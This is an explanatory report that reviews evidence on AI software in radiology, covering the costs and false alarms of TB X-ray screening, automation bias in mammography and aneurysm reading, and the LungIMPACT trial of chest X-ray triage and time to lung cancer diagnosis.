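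Follow-up tests are also becoming cheaper. The new tests that WHO (2026) recommends for use near the patient cost less than half as much as many existing molecular tests. In Johnson and colleagues' project, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 meant about two and a half times as many sputum tests, but the average cost per confirmed case rose only from $1,151 to $1,299 because the fixed cost of the X-rays was spread over more cases.

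Some people counted as false alarms are later diagnosed with TB. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software* reports on 483 people in South Africa who lived with someone who had drug-resistant TB. More than 30% of those with a high AI score and a negative routine sputum test were later diagnosed with TB, either after more thorough testing or during follow-up. These people were at unusually high risk, so the share would be lower in a screening camp for the general population.

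When specificity is low, follow-up tests on false alarms can cost more than the screening itself. At 1% prevalence and $18 a test, a day of 150 scans would generate about $1,000 of tests on false alarms with DeepCxR's specificity, and about $140 with the specificity that Sung and colleagues found for qXR. Screening the 150 people would cost about $660 at Uganda's average cost per person.

Confirmatory tests make errors too. CIDRAP's *No sputum needed* reports that MiniDock MTB, one of the new tests, had 85.7% sensitivity and 97.6% specificity on sputum from 1,380 patients. If a unit used this test on DeepCxR's 56 false alarms and one true case a day, more than half of the positive results would be wrong. The true figure is probably lower. In Uganda, only 0.8% of people with AI scores between 0.1 and 0.2 tested positive on a similar test, so the false-positive rate there was at most 0.8%.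 At that rate, up to about three positive results in ten would be wrong. A false positive on a confirmatory test is much more serious than a wasted sputum test, because the patient would start months of unnecessary treatment. Johnson and colleagues add that in some places many people start TB treatment without any laboratory confirmation, so a false alarm from the software can lead directly to treatment.

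Published studies rarely contain the figures needed to judge the reply at a particular site. *Mapping the current economic evidence on computer-assisted diagnosis of tuberculosis* (2026), a review, found little evidence on how many confirmatory tests each threshold saves. To settle the question, a site would need to measure:

- the prevalence of TB among the people it actually screens
- sensitivity and specificity for its own software version, threshold and X-ray machine, including tests on a random sample of cleared people
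- the full cost of a confirmatory test, including the patient's travel and lost wages
- the number of tests its laboratory can run each day
- the share of flagged people who complete the test, and the share who start treatment without a positive result.

Laboratory capacity may limit screening before cost does. With DeepCxR's accuracy at 1% prevalence, a laboratory that can run 40 tests a day could test everyone flagged from only about 105 scans, so a unit taking 150 scans a day would send some flagged people home without a test. With the radiologists' accuracy, the same laboratory could handle about 340 scans a day.

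## Whether clinicians catch the system's mistakes

A laboratory test can correct a false alarm, but no later step corrects a missed case, because the person has gone home. The only safeguard on the day is a clinician who looks at the same scan and disagrees with the software's result, so the safety case for a fast system often depends on this check.

At DeepCxR's sensitivity, software that screened 1,000 people with TB would miss 141 of them. If a reader caught 70% of those misses, 42 patients would remain undiagnosed, compared with 85 if the reader caught 40%.

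Automation bias weakens clinicians' check on the system in two ways. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes commission errors, in which a person adopts wrong advice without examining it, from omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a radiologist might recall a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless spot, or miss a tumour because the software left it unmarked.

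### Following wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that appeared to come from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

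| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so there are no unaided readings for comparison. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the rest, which would explain part of the drop in accuracy, but difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 80% to 20%.

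*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports a German experiment with a real product. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software and once without. The software had marked something harmless on ten of the scans. The first two rows below count the radiologists' judgements of those false marks, 30 per group.

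| | Inexperienced, without and with AI | Moderately experienced, without and with AI | Very experienced, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated "certainly not an aneurysm" | 19 and 7 | 18 and 14 | 19 and 19 |
| Recommended a follow-up MRI | 9 and 21 | 7 and 9 | 8 and 6 |
| Average reading time, all scans | 228 s and 164 s | 157 s and 126 s | 154 s and 118 s |

The false marks did not sway the most experienced radiologists. The least experienced saved about a minute per scan but ordered 12 more MRIs per 30 readings of scans with false marks. That is a poor trade for a department short of scanner time. Two of the nine radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked spot for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm.

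The same inexperienced readers gained most from the software when it was right. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a drop that could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues included some scans with false alarms but none with aneurysms the software had missed, so they could not measure omission errors. But many of their readers assumed the maker had tuned a commercial product for high sensitivity, and showed little concern about what it might miss.

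### Missing what the software leaves unmarked

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI and the same 60 six weeks later with Lunit, a commercial AI product, while cameras tracked their eyes. The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed and 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked.

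The readers' median sensitivity on the 14 missed cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers found to five or six.

The false marks did no such harm, and specificity on the 14 wrongly marked mammograms rose from 21% to 39% with AI. These images were already confusing, since unaided readers would have recalled about four in five of the women, and the marks may even have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the software had placed three marks, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, and two did with it, perhaps because they took the low scores to mean that the marks were probably nothing.

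The eye-tracking data only partly explain the missed cancers. Readers fixated on 0.44 points per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without. Taib's team interprets this as reduced search effort (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). But the fixation rate fell by only 6%, while sensitivity fell by nearly half. The readers may have looked at some of the tumours and dismissed them because the software had not marked them. The team notes that it tested one product on readers with little experience of AI.

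When emergency triage software misses a bleed, the patient waits behind the flagged patients. Radiologists may also read that patient's scan less carefully because it has no alert, as they seem to do with mammograms that lack a mark. This is an extrapolation, because few studies have directly measured how radiologists read scans that an emergency tool left unflagged.

The loss of sensitivity is easier to measure when nobody reads the images that the AI clears. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* describes a design in which ophthalmologists saw only the images that the AI flagged. Sensitivity fell for diabetic retinopathy and age-related macular degeneration, but not for blocked retinal veins. A more cautious threshold recovered some of the loss for diabetic retinopathy with little extra reading, but for macular degeneration it recovered little and added far more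 work.

Cleared scans are also hard to read well because so few of them show cancer. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, pointed out in an editorial covered by Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more targets as targets become rarer. In his example, removing half of the scans, all cancer-free, doubles prevalence in the rest from 0.4% to 0.8%. Readers who check the removed half see cancer less often than they would in ordinary screening. At Johns Hopkins, radiologists found eight cancers among the women in the software's low-risk group, or roughly one in 1,900, so they caught some of its misses, but nobody knows how many they overlooked. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises experiments by Kunar and colleagues in which prompts reduced the effect of rarity, but people missed more cancers when the prompts were wrong.

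### Does a faster pace weaken the check?

Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure directly, but in pathology rather than radiology. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. In each round, the experts judged half of the images under time pressure.

The AI improved the experts' estimates overall. In about 7% of cases, though, a wrong AI figure led an expert to abandon a correct judgement, close to the 6% to 11% that earlier studies found in other medical fields. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

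The researchers also measured how far each expert moved towards the AI's figure. One common measure, the weight of advice, is:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first says 40%, sees an AI figure of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 0.5. In a related statistical model, the AI's figure influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate, and its influence grew when time was short. The effect of time pressure is worrying because a department that uses software to read more scans per day may also make its staff more dependent on the software.

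It is less clear whether speed alone causes mistakes. AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* reports a study in which neuroradiologists read an average of 46.6 scans on shifts when they made an error and 34.1 on shifts when they did not. This gap does not by itself show that speed causes mistakes, because a busy shift is more likely to contain an error even if the risk per scan never changes. If the number of scans per shift had a standard deviation of about 21, a constant error rate per scan would produce the whole gap.

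Studies that compare individual reports found little:

- AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison of reports that contained discrepancies with control reports. Radiologists had spent 1.2 and 1.0 minutes on the X-rays, and 25.8 and 25.0 minutes on the CT scans. The samples were only 30 X-rays and 27 CT scans.
- *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* covers 8,338 emergency reports by 14 junior radiologists. Seniors corrected 25.1% of the daytime reports, written at about 26 an hour, and 21.9% of the night-time ones, written at about 20 an hour, a difference that could be chance. Individual radiologists' rates ranged from under 4% to over 60%, so who wrote the report mattered far more.

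The review *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling the reading rate raises omission errors by 25%. If that estimate is right, reading faster could sometimes be worthwhile. A radiologist who misses ten cases in 100 would miss 12.5 in 100 at double speed, but would find 175 cases in the time it used to take to find 90. The faster pace would help patients whose scans would otherwise go unread, but harm those whose scans a colleague would have read at the usual speed.

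Some small experiments in which radiologists read CT scans faster than usual did find more major misses. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports Muroff and Berlin's criticism that many studies of speed used only a few radiologists and a limited number of scans. This criticism is fair, so the null results above cannot establish that any given pace is safe.

AI-assisted reading can be faster without being worse. The radiologists in the aneurysm experiment read about a quarter faster with the software, and their overall sensitivity rose from 88% to 97%. But those scans contained aneurysms that the software had found. Nobody measured how many of the films that the Changi radiologists read in 12 seconds were abnormal.

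### Overruling the software when it is right

Clinicians can also distrust software too much. The clearest evidence comes from the Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening (AIMS) project, a collaboration between Google and several NHS organisations. The project also included the London trial run that Kelly's team reported. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two screening centres to compare the original two human readers with the first human reader paired with Google's software. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it under each centre's own rules. The researchers had 39 months of follow-up, so they could count cancers found after the screen.

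Before arbitration, a recall by either reader counts as a detection in the table below.

| | Two human readers, before and after arbitration | One human reader and AI, before and after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged of cancers found at that screen | 100% and 92.6% | 99.1% and 92.3% |
| Share flagged of interval cancers | 15.4% and 5.9% | 32.4% and 8.8% |
| Share flagged of cancers found at the next screen | 12.8% and 5.5% | 34.0% and 8.1% |
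| Specificity | 91.3% and 96.5% | 88.2% and 96.8% |

With AI as the second reader, the pair flagged more than twice as many of the later cancers, but arbitration removed most of that advantage. After arbitration, screening with AI was non-inferior to screening with two human readers but did not find cancers earlier. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) reports that in the other AIMS study the software alone detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader. In the study by Warren's team, the detection rate after arbitration was 7.8 per 1,000 with AI and 7.6 without. The two studies covered different groups of women and made different comparisons, but the contrast shows that the accuracy of software alone predicts little about the results of a programme in which people make the final decision.

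The arbitrators also correctly overruled the software on 2,307 of the 3,124 occasions when it had recalled a woman without cancer. They wrongly overruled it on 93 cancers, or about one cancer for every 25 false alarms they removed. The original NHS screening had found only 13 of those 93 cancers. The rest were interval cancers or were found at the next screen.

The figure of 93 also overstates how badly the arbitrators performed. Warren and colleagues knew the tumour's position in 84 of the cases. In 36 of these, the software had marked the wrong place, and follow-up tests aimed there might well have found nothing. In 24, it had marked only the tumour. In the other 24, it had marked a tumour but also marked harmless areas or missed a second tumour. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms for comparison, which the software does not analyse. An arbitrator who saw no change since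 the last screen had a sensible reason to disagree with the software.

Replacing the second reader halved the number of initial human reads, or cut it by 46% if women whose images the software could not handle are included. But the extra disagreements raised the number of arbitrations by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other. Warren and colleagues assumed that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single read and reported time savings of 36% and 44%. They appear to have calculated these as a share of initial reading time alone. If the baseline also includes existing arbitration time, the savings are about 33% and 34%.

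The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial found the same reluctance in real screening. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) examined how the consensus panel handled mammograms flagged by the software or by a radiologist. According to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, the panel recalled 4.6% of the women flagged by the software and 14.2% of those flagged by a radiologist. Of the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the software had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by a radiologist. Per 1,000 flags, that is 46 recalls and ten cancers found for the software, and 142 recalls and five cancers found for the radiologists. The panel might have found more cancers by acting on more of the software's flags, but nobody can tell how many.

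Readers seem to hold software to a stricter standard than they hold colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), second readers in Strasbourg reviewed 220 women's mammograms with marks from a first reader, either a radiologist or AI. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI error as after a human one, mostly because the second readers rejected the AI's false alarms. They also dismissed 13 correct cancer marks, all of them the AI's.

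The second readers' scrutiny did not make up for the software's lower specificity. Final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a human did. Second readers were poor at catching cancers the first reader had missed, whether that reader was the AI or a human, and corrected 20 of 52 such readings.

This scepticism can coexist with the automation bias in the earlier experiments. In Strasbourg and in the AIMS study, people mostly rejected marks that they could inspect and find unconvincing. In Taib's experiment, the damage came from cancers the system had not marked, so readers had no mark to assess. On this evidence, a human check is better at removing false alarms than at finding cases the system missed.

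### How far the experiments apply to practice

Supporters of AI reading object that these test sets contain far more errors than routine screening does. With five cancers per 1,000 women and software that finds 80% of them, a reader would see a cancer the software had missed about once per 1,000 mammograms. Taib's readers saw 14 in 60, and Dratsch's radiologists saw 12 wrong suggestions in 50.

The 39% figure should not be taken as the sensitivity of a working programme, but that does not show that practice is safer. Tests may overstate how well readers catch the system's mistakes, because frequent errors make readers suspicious. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave 94 radiographers and students advice on bone X-rays from a model that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations, and their trust in it fell during the study. A screening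 reader who sees the software succeed for months has no such warning. Readers in a test also expect to find many cancers and may search harder. But no patient depends on their answers, so they may take less care than at work.

A second objection is that Dratsch and colleagues simulated the AI's advice. Real systems tend to fail on difficult images, where a person might fail too, but simulated advice can be wrong about easy ones, which weakens the comparison with practice. The objection does not apply to Taib's experiment, which used the actual errors of a commercial product.

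Clinicians with AI can still do better overall, even if they do worse on the cases it gets wrong. Suppose software marks 80% of cancers, and readers lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on the 20% it misses, as in Taib's experiment. That lowers their overall sensitivity by 6.4 points, so the marks must raise sensitivity on the other 80% by more than eight points to produce a net gain. The gain needed is about four points with software that marks 90% of cancers, and about 12 with software that marks 73%, the average in the review by Ciurescu's team. The software's errors matter less to the total as it improves, but patients whose cancers it misses are still worse off than they would have been without it.

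Several studies suggest that the gain can be large enough. In the MASAI trial, AI-supported reading was more sensitive than double reading and equally specific. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a study in which an AI workflow raised the recall rate from 9.06% to 10.4% and the share of recalled women who had cancer from 3.38% to 3.89%, which works out to about four cancers detected per 1,000 women instead of three. Specialist breast radiologists showed no significant change, so the benefit went mainly to general radiologists.

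Eye-tracking suggests that the gain and the loss have the same cause, which is that AI narrows where radiologists look. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, compared radiologists reading mammograms with and without AI. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, they looked at the tumour area for 5.4 seconds with AI and 4.4 without, but their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%. This focus helps when the software has marked the right place, but it could lead radiologists to miss a cancer elsewhere.

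### What might make the check stronger

The most common advice is to read the scan before looking at the software's answer, but an experiment by Pesapane, a Milan radiologist who calls this the easiest protection available, offers it little support. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that his team had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, with 30% of the AI's grades shifted by one category to make them wrong but plausible. When the AI's grade came first, the radiologists followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they read the mammogram first, they changed a correct answer to match the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

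Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer may still help with omission errors, which this experiment was not designed to measure. A radiologist who has already found a tumour knows where it is, whether or not the software marks it. But if radiologists must do a full unaided reading of every scan and then check the AI's answer, the software cannot save reading time.

Pesapane's team also tested heatmaps, coloured overlays that show which parts of the image most influenced the software. With heatmaps, the radiologists followed the wrong advice in 17.8% of cases when the AI came first and 17.2% when it came second, about half the earlier rates. Some of the improvement may be due to practice, because the heatmap round always came last. Pesapane warns that a heatmap doesn't explain why those parts influenced the software, and that it can make a wrong answer more convincing.

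Makers and hospitals can also change what the software displays. In the study by Taib's team, Lunit showed only marks with a suspicion score of 10 or more out of 100. Hiding lower scores keeps the screen uncluttered, but it also leaves a tumour that scores 8 unmarked, like healthy tissue. Taib and colleagues advise makers to choose thresholds that reduce missed cancers, since readers can often dismiss false marks. They also advise against increasing the number of marks, because readers took a median of 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more marks and 25 seconds on those with none. A lower threshold produces more marks unless the software itself improves, so a maker can't easily follow both pieces of advice. Taib's team tested only one display setting, so the study can't show which threshold best balances missed cancers against extra marks.

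Warren and colleagues suggest the opposite adjustment for an AI second reader, a stricter threshold that would send fewer cases to arbitration. They also propose showing a confidence value for each mark, which Google's software did not display, and including earlier mammograms in the software's analysis. According to RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*, Gommers's group is testing whether to show the AI's output immediately or only when the radiologist asks for it.

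A more radical design removes the human check on scans where the software's prediction is confident. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a Dutch simulation of this design on 41,469 mammograms, with two radiologists reading the remaining scans. The software's answer can't make radiologists less careful on scans they don't read, but the safety of leaving those scans to the software depends entirely on how often it is confident and wrong.

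Training and warnings have had mixed results. Telling the Strasbourg readers that the first reader was AI raised the share of first-reader errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. Dratsch suggests making users feel accountable for their own decisions, according to RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*. But *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which wrong advice from an AI model still misled physicians who had received training in AI. Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, whose editorial Hall covers, has more confidence in regular tests of the software on each institution's own patients. She argues that even experienced radiologists who are used to software that performs well may not notice when an update makes it worse.

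### Loss of skill

All these remedies depend on clinicians still being able to find disease without help. A 2025 study of colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera, raised doubts about that. AI can mark possible adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer, during the examination. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In the 2025 study, the share for colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% before clinics began using AI routinely to 22.4% afterwards.

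The researchers compared two periods, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some or all of the fall. Sánchez treats the finding as a signal that needs testing, and it may not transfer to radiology, where readers study a still image instead of steering a camera. If the effect is real, a programme would detect less whenever the software was out of service. The effect would also bias later studies, because software would look better than it is when compared with clinicians who have lost skill.

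Years of use could also make readers better at spotting a product's typical failures. The experiments in this section lasted weeks or months, so they cannot show which effect is larger. A programme could find out by having each radiologist read some lists without AI and tracking the detection rate over time, though this would use up some of the reading time the software had saved.

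## Whether faster reading speeds up diagnosis and treatment

Even if software helps a radiologist read faster and the radiologist catches its mistakes, patients may not be treated any sooner. Someone whose X-ray shows a possible lung cancer needs a CT scan, a clinic appointment, usually a biopsy and a team meeting before treatment starts, and there is a wait for each step.

### What one faster step can save

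If reading takes up a fraction f of the total delay and software makes reading k times faster, the total delay falls by a fraction f × (1 − 1/k). This reduction cannot exceed f, however large k is.

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives English figures that help to estimate f. In April 2025, reports on chest X-rays requested by family doctors typically took two days, and patients typically waited 15 days for a chest CT. Reporting made up 12% of the combined 17 days. Halving the reporting time would save one day, and instant reports would save two.

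Earlier reports shorten the time to treatment only if the later steps can also start earlier. Suppose a hospital's lung cancer team meets once a week and reports arrive 13 hours sooner. Most patients would still be discussed at the same meeting, but about one in 13 would make the meeting a week earlier, so the average saving would still be 13 hours. If the earlier meeting is already full, however, each patient who moves into it displaces another, and the average saving is zero.

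### What happens when flagged scans go first

A triage tool that reorders the queue adds no reading capacity, so every scan that moves forward pushes others back. The standard model of a queue with priorities shows by how much. It assumes that scans arrive at random and that reading times vary widely. If s is the average reading time, ρ the share of the time that the reader is busy, and q the share of scans that the tool flags, the average waits before reading starts are:

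- all scans, in order of arrival: ρs / (1 − ρ)
- flagged scans, with triage: ρs / (1 − qρ)
- unflagged scans, with triage: ρs / ((1 − ρ)(1 − qρ))

Here are the results for a reader who takes two minutes per scan and a tool that flags 20% of scans:

| Reader busy | All scans, in order of arrival | Flagged scans, with triage | Unflagged scans, with triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 2 min | 1.1 min | 2.2 min |
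| 90% of the time | 18 min | 2.2 min | 22 min |
| 98% of the time | 98 min | 2.4 min | 122 min |

Triage does not change the average wait over all scans. In the busiest department, however, a sick patient whose scan the tool fails to flag waits 122 minutes instead of 98. If the tool flagged half of all scans, that patient would wait 192 minutes, so false alarms also harm patients whose disease the tool misses.

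People with the disease still benefit as a group. With 90% sensitivity, their average wait would fall from 98 minutes to about 14 in the busiest department. Where the reader is busy only half the time, it would fall from two minutes to about one, which is too small a change to affect anyone's treatment. Scans also pile up overnight and at weekends because nobody is reading them, and reordering them doesn't help until someone starts.

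For *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (2026), Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues interviewed staff at five hospital sites that had installed qXR for a trial. The staff thought its triage function worked, but how useful they found it depended on how busy their department was.

### The LungIMPACT trial

That trial was LungIMPACT, which Woznitza, Smith and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. It ran from July 2023 to December 2024 at five NHS trusts, the organisations that run English hospitals. The investigators randomly assigned weekdays to have AI prioritisation switched on or off. When it was on, qXR sent an alert to the reporting list for every X-ray it classified as abnormal, so that staff could read it immediately. The analysis covered 93,326 X-rays that family doctors had requested for 86,945 adults, and the investigators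 followed the patients until June 2025.

| Median time from chest X-ray to | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47 hours | 34.1 hours |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| CT scan, all CTs | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan, CTs within 14 days only | 8 days | 8 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

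Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Among the 558 patients with lung cancer, stage at diagnosis did not differ significantly either.

The 13 hours saved on the report are about 1% of the 46 days to diagnosis and less than 1% of the time to treatment. Instant reports would have saved the full 47 hours, which is still only 4% of the time to diagnosis. These percentages are approximate because medians of different steps do not add up exactly. The 13 hours also cover flagged and unflagged X-rays together, so flagged patients probably gained more. Still, the result is roughly what the bottleneck argument predicts.

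The time saved on reports may also be larger than a hospital would get by using the alerts every day. When days are randomised, the two groups can share one backlog. A flagged X-ray from a prioritised Tuesday could be read before one left over from an ordinary Monday, which would lengthen the wait in the comparison group. This would make the alerts look better, so it cannot explain why diagnosis came no sooner.

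The median wait for a CT was 53 days, longer than the 44 to 46 days to diagnosis, because the two medians describe different groups. Only a small minority of the people who had a CT had lung cancer. Many of the 13,347 CTs had nothing to do with the original X-ray, and in the records the investigators checked by hand, the X-ray had never prompted a CT done more than 14 days later. The unrelated scans could have hidden a real difference, so the investigators also looked at CTs within 14 days and at those the X-ray report had specifically requested. The requested CTs took a median of six days with prioritisation and seven without, a difference that could also easily be chance.

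One result favours prioritisation. About 34 in every 1,000 patients had a CT within 14 days on prioritised days, compared with 30 on other days, a larger gap than chance would usually produce between groups of this size. If prioritisation caused the difference, it gave about 4 more patients in every 1,000 an early scan. The number who had a CT on the same day as their X-ray was similar, at 88 with prioritisation and 84 without.

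The result does not rule out a saving of several days in time to diagnosis, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer. The investigators designed the trial to detect a saving of ten days. The interval for time to CT, which is based on far more patients, runs from 7% shorter to 2% longer.

### What LungIMPACT did not test

The staff reading the X-rays could see qXR's marks on them on every day of the trial. Only the timing of the AI's information differed between the groups, according to the trial's register entry, ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023). Radiographers, who take the X-rays, could also flag a worrying image on any day. LungIMPACT therefore tested the effect of moving X-rays up the queue and can't show whether reading with AI is better or faster than reading without it.

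The investigators argue that a comparison with no AI would not have shown a meaningful difference in the time to CT. That is a reasonable guess given where the delays occur, but the study did not test it. Software that helps a reader notice a cancer could save far more time than software that moves the X-ray up the list.

In the trial, following up abnormal X-rays that had been reported as normal might have saved more time than faster reports. Of the 558 patients with cancer, 450 had X-rays classified as abnormal by both qXR and the radiology report, and their median time to diagnosis was 38 days. Another 53 had X-rays that qXR classified as abnormal but the radiology report classified as normal, and their diagnosis took 106 days. If those 53 had been diagnosed as quickly as the 450, they would have saved about 68 days each. That is an average of roughly six days per patient across all 558,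 compared with half a day from faster reports.

The six days are an upper limit, because the software can flag 29 kinds of finding and in some of the 53 patients it may have marked something unrelated to the cancer, such as an enlarged heart. The investigators knew of only a few cases in which the reporter had definitely made an error. Another 33 patients had X-rays that both the software and the report called normal, and their median time to diagnosis was 177 days. Neither faster reading nor this software would have shortened that time.

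### The work that disagreements created

The software and the radiology report disagreed about at least one finding on 28,261 X-rays (30.3%). Thoracic radiologists and reporting radiographers reviewed 26,505 of these. They did not review the other 1,756 because the investigators limited reviews of common, less serious findings.

According to the paper's abstract, the reviewers found something needing action in 6,750 cases, but its table of recommendations adds up to 4,994. The difference is exactly the 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed. So about 19% of the reviews led to a recommendation, not the 24% in the abstract. Most of the recommendations concerned minor matters for the family doctor. Reviewers recommended a CT for suspected lung cancer in 672 cases and for a small nodule in 559, and doctors later diagnosed lung cancer in 284 of these cases.

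At two minutes each, the reviews would have taken nearly 900 hours. They were part of the research, so a hospital need not copy them, and according to the investigators, reporters also dismissed most of the software's false alarms quickly. But a hospital that wants to catch the cancers on which software and reporter disagree has to do some version of this work, using the same staff whose reading the software was meant to speed up. Staff whom Stavropoulou and colleagues interviewed also worried that a cautious tool would lead to more CT referrals. Patients wait longest for CT, so extra referrals could lengthen the delay that the software was supposed to cut.

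### Why the early result looked better

In late 2024 the same trial seemed to be succeeding. Carey's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing* reported interim results that Woznitza had presented at a radiology conference. The median time to CT was 27 days with prioritisation and 32 without, and the time to urgent referral was 10 days compared with 14. The article gives the difference in time to CT as 27%, but the medians differ by only 16%. Time to diagnosis did not differ significantly, and it was slightly longer with prioritisation among the 191 cancers found by then.

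The interim CT result came from 2,750 scans, about a fifth of the final number. There had also been less time for patients to have a late CT, which probably explains why both interim medians were so much shorter than the final 53 days. The advantage disappeared in the full data, so the interim figures would have misled a hospital deciding whether to buy the alerts.

### When an earlier report did lead to an earlier diagnosis

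An earlier trial without AI gives the best clue to what was missing. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) describes the radioX trial, which randomised half-day sessions at a London hospital. In one group, a specially trained radiographer reported the X-ray before the patient left, and patients with a suspicious result could have a CT the same day. The median time to diagnosis was 32 days in that group and 63 days in the other.

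Reports in the comparison group took a median of only one hour, so the trial brought the typical report forward by just an hour. It brought the diagnosis forward by a month. The next step differed because the patient was still in the building when the CT became available. Fifteen patients with lung cancer had their CT on the same day.

RadioX was small, with 49 cancers at one hospital, and the investigators changed the main outcome from time to treatment to time to diagnosis because the date of diagnosis was easier to define. A neighbouring hospital with ordinary reporting also had a median of 63 days, so the comparison group is less likely to have been unusually slow. In LungIMPACT, by contrast, hospitals kept their usual arrangements after the report. Only 172 patients had a same-day CT, and 477 had one within the 72 hours that English guidance allows after a suspicious X-ray. In UCLH's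 press statement, *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, Nick Woznitza said the bottleneck was "everything that happens next", not the reporting.

A Glasgow trial called RADICAL combined the use of qXR to prioritise X-rays with a target of a CT within 72 hours. In interviews for *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* (Steel, Duncan and colleagues, 2026), staff thought that patients with suspicious X-rays now reached a CT within days. One patient with lung cancer recalled a CT after three or four days and treatment within three weeks. Some people with normal X-rays had waited several weeks for their results, although they may have waited just as long before. These are impressions from 16 staff and eight patients. The trial evaluated 87,000 X-rays at nine hospitals, according to the University of Glasgow's *The RADICAL Study*, and most of its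 papers are still in preparation. If patients do reach a CT sooner, the trial won't be able to separate the software's effect from that of the new CT arrangements.

The British government is more confident that AI speeds up diagnosis. Eleven weeks after the LungIMPACT paper appeared, the Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) announced £20 million to put AI chest X-ray tools in every English trust by 2029. It credits the tools with a faster diagnosis or all-clear for more than four million patients. It cites radiologists now taking an average of four days to analyse scans, compared with eight days previously "for the most complex cases". If the eight days refer only to complex cases and the four days to all cases, the comparison is unfair. Even if the tools do save four days, the saving is in reporting time, and in LungIMPACT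 faster reports did not lead to faster diagnosis. The tools may still be worth their cost if they improve accuracy, which LungIMPACT did not test.

### How much time reading takes in breast screening

Faster reading might also help by freeing radiologists to work on the steps where patients wait. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) calculated how much time this could free in Norway's breast screening programme, where two radiologists read every mammogram.

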